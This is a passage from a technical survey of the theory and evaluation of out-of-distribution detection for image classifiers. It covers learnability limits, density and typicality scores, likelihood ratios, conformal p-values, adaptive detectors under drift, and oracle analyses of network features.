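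Another assumption is that the ID support is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The learner can then safely accept the convex hull of the training samples, which is the smallest convex region containing them. This works in one dimension but can fail in two. If the ID support is a disc and nearly all ID inputs lie exactly on its edge, the hull is a polygon that touches the edge only at training samples, so it excludes nearly every new ID input. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules this case out, but inputs can still concentrate near the edge, and the closer they are to it, the more samples the learner needs.

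| Assumptions about the domains | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | If the diameter of the ID support has a known limit |
| Disjoint supports, Hölder-continuous ID or OOD density | Yes | If the diameter of the ID support has a known limit |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, two or more dimensions | No | No |
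| The same, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No, even with a known limit |

### Why disjoint supports are not enough

The first row of the table strengthens the earlier impossibility theorem for disjoint supports, because it also rules out non-uniform learning. The proof, slightly simplified, uses ID inputs that are uniform on [0, 1], possibly with one tiny gap. Every OOD input equals a single point inside the gap if there is one, and 2 otherwise.

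Any finite sample leaves spaces between neighbouring points, and the learner cannot distinguish real gaps from spaces left by chance. A learner that accepts inputs in these spaces may accept every OOD input, while one that rejects them will reject nearly every ID input if there is no real gap. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α), where α is the share of OOD inputs. At α = 0.1, this bound is 0.09, compared with a risk of 0.10 from accepting every input.

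This example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if ordinary classification is learnable with the same set of rules and every domain meets the linear condition. Both conditions hold for the rules that accept all of [0, 1] except one point. Ordinary classification is learnable because the rules have VC dimension 1: any single point is rejected by some rule, but no rule rejects two. The linear condition holds because, in each domain of the example, one of these rules makes no errors. Yet the learner cannot find the right point.

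Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a no-free-lunch theorem, which explains why a gap of τ is not enough for uniform learning. The theorem applies if the domain space can divide arbitrarily large sets of points into ID and OOD in every possible way, and can shift probability freely within each support. In the proof, the ID distribution is spread evenly over 2N of 3N points, the OOD distribution over the other N, and the learner draws N samples. At least half of the ID points are missing from the sample, and the learner cannot distinguish them from the OOD points. Accepting every unseen point gives a risk of α, rejecting them all gives at least (1 − α)/2, and no strategy can guarantee less than the smaller of the two. When 20% of inputs are OOD, the learner cannot guarantee a risk below 0.2, which it could achieve without any data by accepting every input.

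### Two newer theorems and the meaning of OOD

*GradPCA* (2025) contains a different no-free-lunch theorem. For any detector and any fixed ID distribution, some OOD distribution makes the detector no better than random guessing. This holds even if the ID distribution is completely known.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit on detectors that reduce each input to one score. If many different inputs share the same score, at least two other distributions produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the ID distribution. For example, suppose ID inputs are uniform on [−1, 1] and the score is the distance from zero. Inputs uniform on [0, 1] and inputs uniform on [−1, 0] both have the same distribution of scores as the ID inputs, so every threshold flags the same share of all three.

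The distributions in this proof only change the frequency of inputs that the ID distribution already produces, so they do not contradict the positive results, which require disjoint supports. *GradPCA* recommends making that requirement part of the definition, so that an input is OOD only if it lies outside the ID support. It argues that a detector should find inputs on which the model is likely to fail, whatever distribution they came from. Garov and Chaudhuri similarly see little point in guessing the origin of an input that both distributions can produce, since a classifier would give it the same label either way. But under this definition, a fox that looks exactly like one of the training dogs counts as ID, and the classifier will label it a dog.

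### Checking the assumptions on images and features

In pixel space, disjoint supports always have some gap between them, because two different digital images differ by at least one brightness level in at least one colour channel. τ can therefore be just under one level, but the detector then accepts only exact copies of its training images. A useful τ has to be large enough to reach new photographs of cats and dogs, and ID data alone cannot show whether that is safe. An OOD example that lies too close to an ID input refutes a proposed τ, but OOD examples cannot confirm one, since the next example might lie closer still.

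Garov and Chaudhuri say that separation is common in practice, in the features of suitably trained networks and in benchmarks such as ImageNet against ImageNet-O, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's thousand. They do not measure the gap. Even when the images are separated, their features may not be, because a network may map a fox and a dog to the same vector. The limit on the diameter is easier to satisfy, since Sun and colleagues use feature vectors of unit length, which are never more than 2 apart.

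The theorem also requires a radius no larger than the gap. The usual 95% threshold may correspond to a larger radius, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee about the OOD error.

The other assumptions are no easier to verify. Convexity is implausible for pixels, since the average of two cat photographs is a double exposure. If natural images lie on a thin surface within pixel space, they have no density there, so the ID density cannot be Hölder continuous. Features might satisfy these conditions better, but a finite sample cannot rule out a sudden jump in density between two sampled points. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their results do not yet explain why detectors succeed on so many different benchmarks.

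### Learning from an unlabelled mixture

A system in use also receives inputs that nobody has labelled, some of them ID and some OOD. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, argued that a learner should use them, and Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, developed the theory. Let $h_0$ be the density of ID inputs, $h_1$ the density of OOD inputs and π the share of OOD inputs in the unlabelled data. The density $h_X$ of the unlabelled data then satisfies

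$$\frac{h_X(x)}{h_0(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)}$$

The ratio on the right, $h_1/h_0$, is the ideal score for separating OOD from ID inputs, but the learner has no labelled OOD sample to estimate it from. The learner can instead estimate the ratio on the left, which ranks inputs in the same order whenever π is above zero. It can therefore train an ordinary classifier to distinguish the ID sample from the unlabelled sample, even if most of the unlabelled inputs are ID too.

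In the earlier example, ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and OOD inputs are uniform on [0.5, 1.5]. If one unlabelled input in ten is OOD, the unlabelled data is 0.9 times as dense as the ID data below 0.5, equally dense from 0.5 to 1, and the only data above 1. If the OOD inputs were on [−0.5, 0.5] instead, the pattern would be mirrored, with only unlabelled data below 0. A learner can therefore use the unlabelled sample to tell the two cases apart, which it could not do from ID samples alone.

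The method limits false alarms, so it does not require π. If the limit is 5% of ID inputs, the best detector in the first case flags everything above 1 and a part of the overlap that contains 5% of ID inputs. It catches 55% of OOD inputs, and no detector can do better within that limit because of the overlap.

A finite VC dimension is enough again, as in ordinary classification, and the OOD distribution can be anything. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the share of missed OOD inputs exceeds the lowest share possible with the same set of rules by at most a constant times

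$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{\frac{V\log n-\log\delta}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{V\log m-\log\delta}{m}}\right)$$

with probability 1 − δ, for m ID inputs, n unlabelled inputs and VC dimension V. If the OOD share falls from 10% to 1%, the bound becomes ten times larger, and offsetting that takes roughly a hundred times as much data.

If the unlabelled data contains no OOD inputs, the classifier is trained to separate two samples from the same distribution and can do no better than chance. Blanchard and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a small share of artificial inputs, spread uniformly over the input space. If there are no real OOD inputs, the detector learns from the artificial ones to reject regions where ID inputs are rare. If there are real ones, they outnumber the artificial ones and determine the result.

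Unlabelled data can show that OOD inputs are present but not that they are absent. Blanchard and colleagues derive a lower confidence limit on π, the proportion of OOD inputs, that holds for any distributions. A hospital could use this limit to show that unfamiliar scans are arriving. It could not use the method to rule them out, because Blanchard and colleagues also prove that no useful upper limit holds for all distributions when inputs are continuous. OOD inputs may resemble ID inputs so closely that no sample of a given size reveals them.

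### Filtering the mixture with a neural network

*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to neural networks. Its method, Separate And Learn (SAL), first trains a classifier on labelled ID data. For each unlabelled input in the mixture, SAL treats the classifier's predicted label as correct and computes the gradient of the loss, a vector that shows how the network's weights would have to change to fit that input better. It subtracts the average gradient of the ID training data and finds the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most. SAL marks inputs that lie far out along this direction as likely OOD, using a threshold that about 95% of ID inputs fall below. It then trains a second classifier, the detector, to separate the labelled ID data from these candidates.

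Du and colleagues prove that the filter makes few errors if the first classifier can label ID data almost perfectly, both samples are large, and the mixture's gradients differ enough from those of ID data. The second classifier's error then approaches the lowest achievable. However, the proof requires the number of labelled inputs to grow in proportion to the number of weights, and the network in their experiments has far more weights than its 25,000 labelled images. The theorem therefore suggests why SAL might work but gives no numerical guarantee for that network.

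The filter also makes more errors than the final results suggest. When the ID data were CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and the OOD data were texture images, it missed 30% of the OOD images and wrongly selected 3.7% of the ID images. At those rates, if one image in ten is OOD, about a third of the images it selects are ID.

SAL had an average FPR95 of 1.88% on CIFAR-100 across five OOD datasets. WOODS, an earlier method that trained on the same mixtures, averaged 7.80%, and the best of ten detectors that used only ID data averaged 42.81%. But Du and colleagues put images from each OOD test dataset into the corresponding unlabelled training mixture, for instance adding photographs of house numbers before testing on house numbers. The 1.88% therefore measures how well SAL detects a kind of OOD input that it has already encountered without labels. The theorem likewise bounds the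 error only for the OOD distribution in the mixture and gives no guarantee for a kind of input that first appears after training.

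## What statistical scores and tests can guarantee on a fixed model

A designer often has ID data and a finished model, but no outlier examples or unlabelled mixture. The oldest statistical approach suits this situation. It estimates the probability distribution of the ID data and flags any input that is improbable under it. Unlike a cat-dog classifier, a model of the whole distribution has to account for everything in the picture. The designer also doesn't have to guess what the OOD inputs will look like.

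### Density as a score

For continuous inputs, "improbable" usually means that the density, the probability per unit of volume, is low. The score is

$$s_{\text{density}}(x) = \log p_{\text{ID}}(x)$$

With the usual threshold, the detector accepts the smallest region that contains 95% of the ID probability. If OOD inputs were spread evenly over the input space, no detector with the same false-alarm rate would accept fewer of them.

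Neural networks called deep generative models can estimate such densities for images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, mainly studied Glow, which turns an image into a vector with a known Gaussian distribution by a series of invertible steps. Because every step is invertible, the density of the image can be calculated exactly. They trained Glow on one set of images and scored the test images of another:

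| Trained on | Test images | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher density. In both cases, the model gave the unfamiliar images the higher density. For CIFAR-10, the gap is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits per image.

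The whole range of SVHN scores was shifted upwards, so a few odd images did not cause the effect. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, two other kinds of generative model, behaved the same way. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not help, and stopping the training early would not have helped either. A Glow model trained on SVHN's house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single flat colour received the highest densities of all.

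Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the mean and variance of the pixels. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less around them, so they lie nearer the middle of the distribution. If the two means are equal, a second-order approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\left[\nabla^2 \log p \,\left(\Sigma_{\text{OOD}} - \Sigma_{\text{ID}}\right)\right]$$

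where the Σ terms are covariance matrices. The curvature $\nabla^2 \log p$ is negative around a peak, so a smaller OOD variance makes the difference positive. For a simplified Glow, they show that this predicts a higher density for SVHN whatever the network's weights. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicts that fading images towards grey should raise their density.

The same problem occurs in one dimension, even with no estimation error. Suppose ID inputs follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow N(0,¼). The OOD inputs cluster around zero, where the ID density is highest, so they tend to score higher than ID inputs under the exact ID density. This score has an AUROC of 0.295, well below chance.

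### Typicality

An input can also be suspicious because its density is too high. Suppose ID inputs consist of 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from N(0,1). The density is highest where every number is zero, at about 10⁶⁶⁷ times its value at an ordinary sample. Yet the volume near that point is so small that nearly all samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 away from it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore test whether the log-density is close to its usual value. A group of N inputs is typical if

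$$\left| H + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{\text{ID}}(x_i) \right| \le \epsilon$$

where H, the entropy, is the average of $-\log p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ over ID inputs. The test can be applied to a single input by setting N to 1. In the example, the point at zero differs from the usual log-density by 1,536, about 39 standard deviations, so the test flags it. The test also caught the OOD images in several of the cases where plain density had failed.

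However, Li and colleagues point out that the choice of what should be typical is partly arbitrary. For a standard Gaussian, the test checks the length of the vector, but it could also check the average of its coordinates, which should be near 0. The all-zero vector would pass this second test even though it fails the first. A vector of 3,072 ones passes the length test exactly but fails the average test, because its average is 1.

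### Bad models or a bad principle?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that better models would not fix the problem, because density depends on how the data is represented. If an invertible function f re-expresses each input as z = f(x), no information is lost, but the density changes:

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\left|\det \partial f / \partial x\right|}$$

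Stretching a region of the input space lowers the density there, and squeezing it raises the density. For example, if x follows N(0, 1), replacing each x with its cumulative probability makes the values uniform on [0, 1]. Every input then has the same density, so neither a density score nor a typicality test can flag any of them.

Under mild conditions, an invertible change of representation can provably give every point any chosen positive density. In two or more dimensions, another kind of change can swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

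The pixel example needs no contrived transformation. It consists of 15,625 generated pixels, nearly all of them close to black, with about one in a thousand white and one in ten thousand a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies. But the near-black pixels are spread over a volume of colours a thousand times larger than that of the white pixels, so the two groups have the same density. The exact density therefore flags only the dark grey pixels, which are barely visible.

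Le Lan and Dinh accept that nobody chooses a representation in order to fool a detector, but they note that cameras, image processing and downsampling all transform the data without regard to anomalies. If a designer has good reason to think that density in one representation tracks what matters, that reason is an assumption about outliers, and Le Lan and Dinh want the designer to state it openly.

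In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath (2021) blame the models instead. They assume that the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, so the true ID density of an OOD image such as a house number is zero, and a model that gives it a high density has estimated badly. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the supports overlap, and that in general nobody knows whether anomalies lie outside the ID support.

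Both arguments are valid under their own assumptions. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, an exact density would separate them perfectly. But practical density models spread some probability over the whole input space, and the training data does not determine how they distribute it where there are no examples. Both sides also agree that no test can beat chance against every possible OOD distribution, which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved and Jaziri and colleagues later extended.

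### Likelihood ratios and two Gaussians

The ideal score, as in Blanchard and colleagues' method, is the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}$$

Flagging the inputs with the highest values of this ratio catches at least as many OOD inputs as any other test with the same false-alarm rate (the Neyman-Pearson lemma). Le Lan and Dinh's objection also does not apply to the ratio, because a change of representation multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

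Suppose ID inputs follow N(0,1) and OOD inputs follow N(2,1). The ID density ranks inputs by their distance from zero, so its AUROC is the probability that a random ID value X is closer to zero than a random OOD value Y. This happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. Both follow N(2,2) and they are independent, so with Φ as the cumulative standard normal distribution,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(\sqrt{2})^2 + \Phi(-\sqrt{2})^2 = 0.921^2 + 0.079^2 = 0.855$$

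The likelihood ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, which rises with x. The best detector therefore ranks inputs by x, with larger values more likely to be out-of-distribution. Its AUROC is the probability that Y exceeds X, which is Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921.

If the OOD inputs follow N(−2,1) instead, the density score still reaches 0.855, but ranking by x falls to 0.079. As with the OOD intervals on either side of the ID interval, the designer cannot tell from the ID data which way to rank. If the OOD inputs came equally from both sides, the likelihood ratio would rise with distance from zero in either direction, and the density score would be optimal. The density score is therefore a sensible choice when the direction is unknown, although it did worse than chance against N(0,¼).

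In practice, designers replace the unknown OOD density with a background distribution. Thresholding the density alone amounts to assuming a uniform background. Le Lan and Dinh list several alternatives, including ID data with added noise and the distribution implied by a compression program. A program that stores an image in L(x) bits implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-L(x)}$. Dividing the ID density by this probability gives the score

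$$\log_2 p_{\text{ID}}(x) + L(x)$$

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that generative models assign lower densities to more complex images, and that correcting for complexity made the models effective OOD detectors. For example, a flat-coloured image has a high density but compresses to a very small file, so the correction removes its unfair advantage. Such a correction compares the model's density with a background density, which is a guess about OOD inputs, and it works only if that guess is reasonably good. Training on example outliers is another way to estimate the ratio of the two densities.

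### When a better fit detects less

Li and colleagues use the same pair of Gaussians to show that fitting the ID data better can make detection worse. Suppose the designer models the ID data as N(μ,1) and ranks inputs by the model's density. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model is from the true distribution:

| Mean of the model, μ | KL divergence from the ID data | AUROC if OOD is N(2,1) | AUROC if OOD is N(−2,1) |
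|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −3 | 4.5 | 0.921 | 0.081 |

Moving the model's mean away from the OOD data makes large values less probable under the model, so the density score ranks inputs more nearly by x. The wrong model detects one kind of OOD input better because its mean happens to be shifted away from those inputs. The last column shows how much the same error worsens detection when the OOD inputs lie on the other side.

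They found a similar pattern with real features, taken from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They fitted one Gaussian per class, the model behind the Mahalanobis score, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores how much the features vary in each direction. The fit to ID data steadily worsened, while the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from outside ImageNet's thousand classes, steadily improved.

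In another test, Li and colleagues trained versions of RealNVP, an invertible model like Glow, on photographs of celebrities' faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models with the poorest fit detected badly, but detection did not keep improving as the fit did, and eventually declined. They also tested the Diffusion Transformer, a much stronger image generator trained on ImageNet, using its denoising loss as the score. It detected plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist fairly well but failed badly on textures. When they added noise to texture images, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on them.

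These tests show that a designer cannot choose a detector by checking how well it fits held-out ID data. They don't show that worse-fitting models are better detectors in general, because each test uses a particular OOD dataset, and the better-fitting model might be the better detector on another.

Li and colleagues give another reason for the mismatch. If the ID data contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, and dogs and cats are equally common, then each cat breed is 100 times as common as each dog breed. A model that tracks breeds therefore rates every dog as far more anomalous than any cat. Only the categories "dog" and "cat" matter for a detector meant to catch other animals, but the ID data does not determine which level of detail is right.

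### Conformal p-values

Whatever the score, a conformal p-value turns it into a test with a known false-alarm rate. The designer sets aside n ID inputs that played no part in building the score. For a new input x, where a lower score is more suspicious, the p-value is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

Suppose there are 99 calibration inputs and 2 of them score no higher than the new input. The p-value is (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03, so a test at the 5% level flags the new input. If 7 had scored no higher, the p-value would be 0.08 and the input would pass.

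If the new input is ID, it is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new score is therefore among the lowest five with probability 5/100, or less if there are ties. This holds for any ID distribution, even if the score separates ID from OOD inputs poorly. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. The rate for an individual set of 99 varies around 5%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

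Like any threshold set on ID data alone, the test has no guaranteed limit on misses. With a large calibration set, the scores from the Gaussian example give these results:

| Score | ID inputs flagged | OOD inputs caught, N(2,1) | OOD inputs caught, N(−2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID density | 5% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| x, larger is more suspicious | 5% | 63.9% | 0.01% |
| A random number | 5% | 5% | 5% |

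All three tests are equally valid, including the one that ignores the input. A p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean the input has a 3% chance of being ID. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are OOD, the density test flags about 50 ID inputs and catches 5 OOD ones, so about nine in ten of its alarms are false.

### Detectors that poison themselves

The false-alarm guarantee fails once ID inputs in use differ from the calibration inputs, for instance because a hospital has adjusted its scanner. Some detectors are designed to adapt to such changes by learning from the unlabelled inputs they receive. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, preprint, July 2026) studies how this can go wrong.

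One such detector keeps a dictionary of suspected OOD inputs and treats new inputs that resemble them as more suspicious. It adds the most suspicious inputs from each batch to the dictionary, always a fixed share, so it adds ID inputs even when the batch contains no OOD inputs. Similar ID inputs are then treated as more suspicious and are more likely to be added later.

Let ρ be the share of the dictionary that is really ID. Balachandran finds that the expected share of new additions that are ID is approximately a + bρ. If b is below 1, the dictionary settles at ρ = a/(1 − b), capped at 1. With 1% of inputs OOD, the measured values are a = 0.94 and b = 0.03, which gives ρ = 0.97. With 50% OOD, they are a = 0.02 and b = 0.90, which gives ρ = 0.20. Detection is therefore most at risk when OOD inputs are rare. At 1%, the quota causes nearly all the damage and the feedback adds little.

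Across 96 combinations of network and dataset, this detector's AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than with no updating when OOD inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream. A repeat with new random seeds gave a loss of 0.114. The proposed safeguard ignores the dictionary's current contents and adds an input only if its conformal p-value against a fixed set of ID data is small enough. This kept ρ at or below 0.111 in the main experiments. But even the clean dictionary did not improve detection, so the safeguard mainly prevents harm that could also be avoided by not using a dictionary.

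### Drift and contamination look the same

A threshold that is never updated can give more false alarms than intended. Balachandran calibrated thresholds on training data to give 10% false alarms, but they gave an average of 19.4% on test data. Some of this excess may have arisen because the networks or the feature scaling had been fitted to the same training data. Thresholds set on held-out test data gave 10.0%.

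It might seem possible to correct the threshold by watching the unlabelled stream, but the preprint proves that this cannot fully work. Suppose the old threshold flags the most suspicious 10% of ID inputs, and the stream now has 14.5% of its inputs above it. There are at least two explanations:

- The ID data has drifted, and every input is still ID.
- The ID data is unchanged, but 5% of the stream is OOD, with scores distributed exactly like those of the most suspicious tenth of ID inputs. The share above the threshold is then 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%.

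The full distribution of scores is the same in both cases, so without labels a detector must set its threshold the same way. To keep false alarms at 10% under drift, it can flag only 10/14.5 = 69% of the inputs above the old threshold. Under contamination, it then catches only 69% of the OOD inputs, although the old threshold would have caught them all at an acceptable false-alarm rate. For a false-alarm limit α and an OOD share π, the ceiling is

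$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

This limits the method of Blanchard and colleagues, which can show that unfamiliar scans are arriving only if the ID sample still represents current ID data. If the scanner may also have changed, a shift in the unlabelled scans is not enough to conclude that any of them are OOD.

Balachandran's correction, certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), keeps the false-alarm limit and accepts more misses. It first computes p-values for a window of n recent inputs against the old ID data, then estimates the OOD share:

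$$\hat{\pi} = 1 - \frac{\#\{i : p_i > 1/2\}}{n/2}$$

Without drift, about half of ID inputs have p-values above ½, but almost no clearly unusual inputs do. If 1,800 of 4,000 inputs have p-values above ½, the estimated share of unusual inputs is 1 − 1,800/2,000 = 10%. Allowing for sampling error at a 5% error setting raises this to an upper limit $\hat{\pi}_{\text{up}}$ of 14.3%. With α = 0.1, CDC calculates α(1 − 0.143) = 8.6%, subtracts a further margin of 2.2 points, and flags the most suspicious 6.4% of the stream.

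The limit holds because even if every flagged input were ID, the false-alarm rate could be at most

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\hat{\pi}_{\text{up}})}{1-\pi}$$

which does not exceed α as long as $\hat{\pi}_{\text{up}}$ is at least π. Drift that makes ID inputs look more suspicious raises the estimate, which is the safe direction. OOD inputs that look like ordinary ID inputs lower it, and without labels nobody can check which effect is larger. The possible damage is modest when OOD inputs are rare: with π = 10% and an estimate of zero, the false-alarm rate could reach 11.1% instead of 10%. Alternatively, the designer can fix an upper limit on π in advance, and the guarantee then holds for any OOD inputs up to that limit.

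Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 runs where drift had pushed false alarms to at least 12% and at most 10% of inputs were OOD. Its false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. At the median, it caught 67% as many OOD inputs as a threshold set with labelled ID data. The theory assumes that the inputs in a window are independent. The version that allows for bursts needs much wider margins, but the standard version also stayed within the limit in the 840 runs with bursts. Some of the lost detection comes from CDC's safety margins, so a better method might recover it, but the ceiling κ would still apply to any method without labels. Labelling inputs from the stream could show whether the ID data had drifted or OOD inputs had arrived.

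## Oracle tests of how much signal the last layers hold

A p-value is only as useful as the score it is computed from, and that score can use only information in the network's features. Li and colleagues tried to measure how much of a detector's error comes from the features and how much from the score. They used oracles, diagnostic detectors given OOD examples that a real detector would not have. The results are their main evidence that detectors built on a classifier answer the wrong question.

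### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

The experiment used two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16), all trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. For each network and OOD dataset, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD images using their penultimate features. This oracle ranks images by a weighted sum of their features. They measured its AUROC on held-out images.

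If the oracle reaches 0.9, they attribute the remaining 0.1 to indistinguishable features. They call this error irreducible, reasoning that if a classifier trained on the OOD data cannot separate OOD from in-distribution data, no detector using the same features can.

A second oracle shows how much irrelevant features harm the Mahalanobis score. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the ID and OOD features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. They attribute the gain over the ordinary score to removing irrelevant features.

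A hypothetical example shows how large this gain can be. Suppose a network has 512 independent features that each follow N(0,1) for ID inputs. OOD inputs differ only in the first feature, which follows N(3,1).

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear oracle | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis score on the first feature alone | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis score on all 512 features | 0.578 |

The ordinary score's total error is 0.422. Indistinguishable features account for 0.017 of it, irrelevant features for 0.389, and other causes for the remaining 0.016. With 512 features, the squared distance for ID inputs averages 512 and has a standard deviation of 32. The shift adds only 9 to the average, so it is hard to detect.

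On the real networks, selecting directions with knowledge of the OOD data raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, this removed nearly all of the error that the linear oracle had shown to be avoidable. But the best directions depended on the OOD dataset. On ViT-S/16, using the top 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse.

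*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) addresses this argument directly and mostly supports it. The preprint proves that if the OOD features have the same covariance as the ID features but a different mean, the Mahalanobis AUROC depends on the size of the mean shift relative to the usual spread, not on its direction. In its example, a shift of 3 in any one of the 512 features gives an AUROC of 0.578. The ID data is the same in all 512 cases, so the designer cannot use it to choose which feature to keep.

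Balachandran also measured the gap on other networks, including a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, a linear oracle on the penultimate features reached 0.953, while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores reached 0.635. An earlier version of the preprint reported that such gaps grow as OOD data gets closer to ID data, with a correlation of −0.79. Balachandran retracted this because the measure of closeness was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035.

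Some of the error that Li and colleagues attribute to irrelevant features may be fixable without OOD data. PCA also discards directions with little variance, and the Mahalanobis score divides by those small variances, which are often poorly estimated. Applying PCA to the ID features alone would help separate the two effects, but Li and colleagues do not report that control. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) removes part of the error without OOD data by scaling every feature vector to the same length before computing the distance. This catches OOD inputs with short feature vectors, which the ordinary score tends to miss.

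### Why a network may confuse dogs with cats

In a smaller test, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. With dogs as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. In a two-dimensional projection, the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The network did not need to learn how cats differ from dogs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks.

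*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains this theoretically. Suppose cats cluster around (1, 0) and dogs around (−1, 0). Only the first coordinate separates them, and under mild assumptions, training drives a linear classifier's weight on the second coordinate to zero. An airplane at (1, 5) then produces the same output as a typical cat. With K classes, the classifier remains sensitive to at most K − 1 directions, which means one for cats and dogs and up to 999 for ImageNet.

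The result extends to nonlinear models. As the training loss approaches zero, so does the output's sensitivity to variables that do not affect the ID label. This extension assumes that the input variables are independent, which is rarely true of photographs, since animals and their backgrounds tend to occur together. It also applies only to the output, so earlier layers may still represent the difference between ID and OOD inputs.

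Long and colleagues conclude that some tests are unreasonable. An unseen dog breed is a fair OOD class for a network trained on ImageNet, which has many breeds, but not for one trained on CIFAR-10, which has a single dog class. Li and colleagues treat failure on such tests as a defect of the detector. Someone who relies on the airplane-cat-truck classifier still gets a wrong label for a dog, whether or not the test was fair.

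Even an accurate estimate of this error applies only to one trained network. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) retrained a ResNet-50 with guidance from a teacher network. On OOD images from outside the training domain, the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score fell from 25.6% to 13.9%. The paper still describes detection of new classes within a narrow training domain as largely unsolved.

### Uncertainty about the label

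Li and colleagues also tested their objection that logit scores don't separate label uncertainty (which ID class is correct) from OOD uncertainty (whether the input is ID). A photograph of a cat beside a dog, for example, is ID but has no single correct label.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to select these images and tested how well logit scores separate them from ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC was only about 0.6. The test is deliberately hard because it keeps the ID images whose labels are most doubtful, but a detector in use would have to handle such images too.

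*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar overlap in networks trained with some incorrect labels. Low-confidence mistakes made up 93.2% of the networks' errors on ID inputs in the pooled results. These mistakes had energy scores in the same range as those of OOD inputs.

Networks can also make the opposite error and score out-of-distribution images much like in-distribution ones. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, and its confidence was nearly the same on dogs as on trucks. On the "striped" images in Textures, logit scores from ImageNet networks were about as good as chance at detecting that the images were out-of-distribution.

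Across 14 networks and the three OOD datasets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the other logit scores also averaged over 60%. A random score would accept 95% of OOD images at this threshold, so the logits contain some signal, but a detector that accepts about two-thirds of OOD images is of little use as a safeguard.

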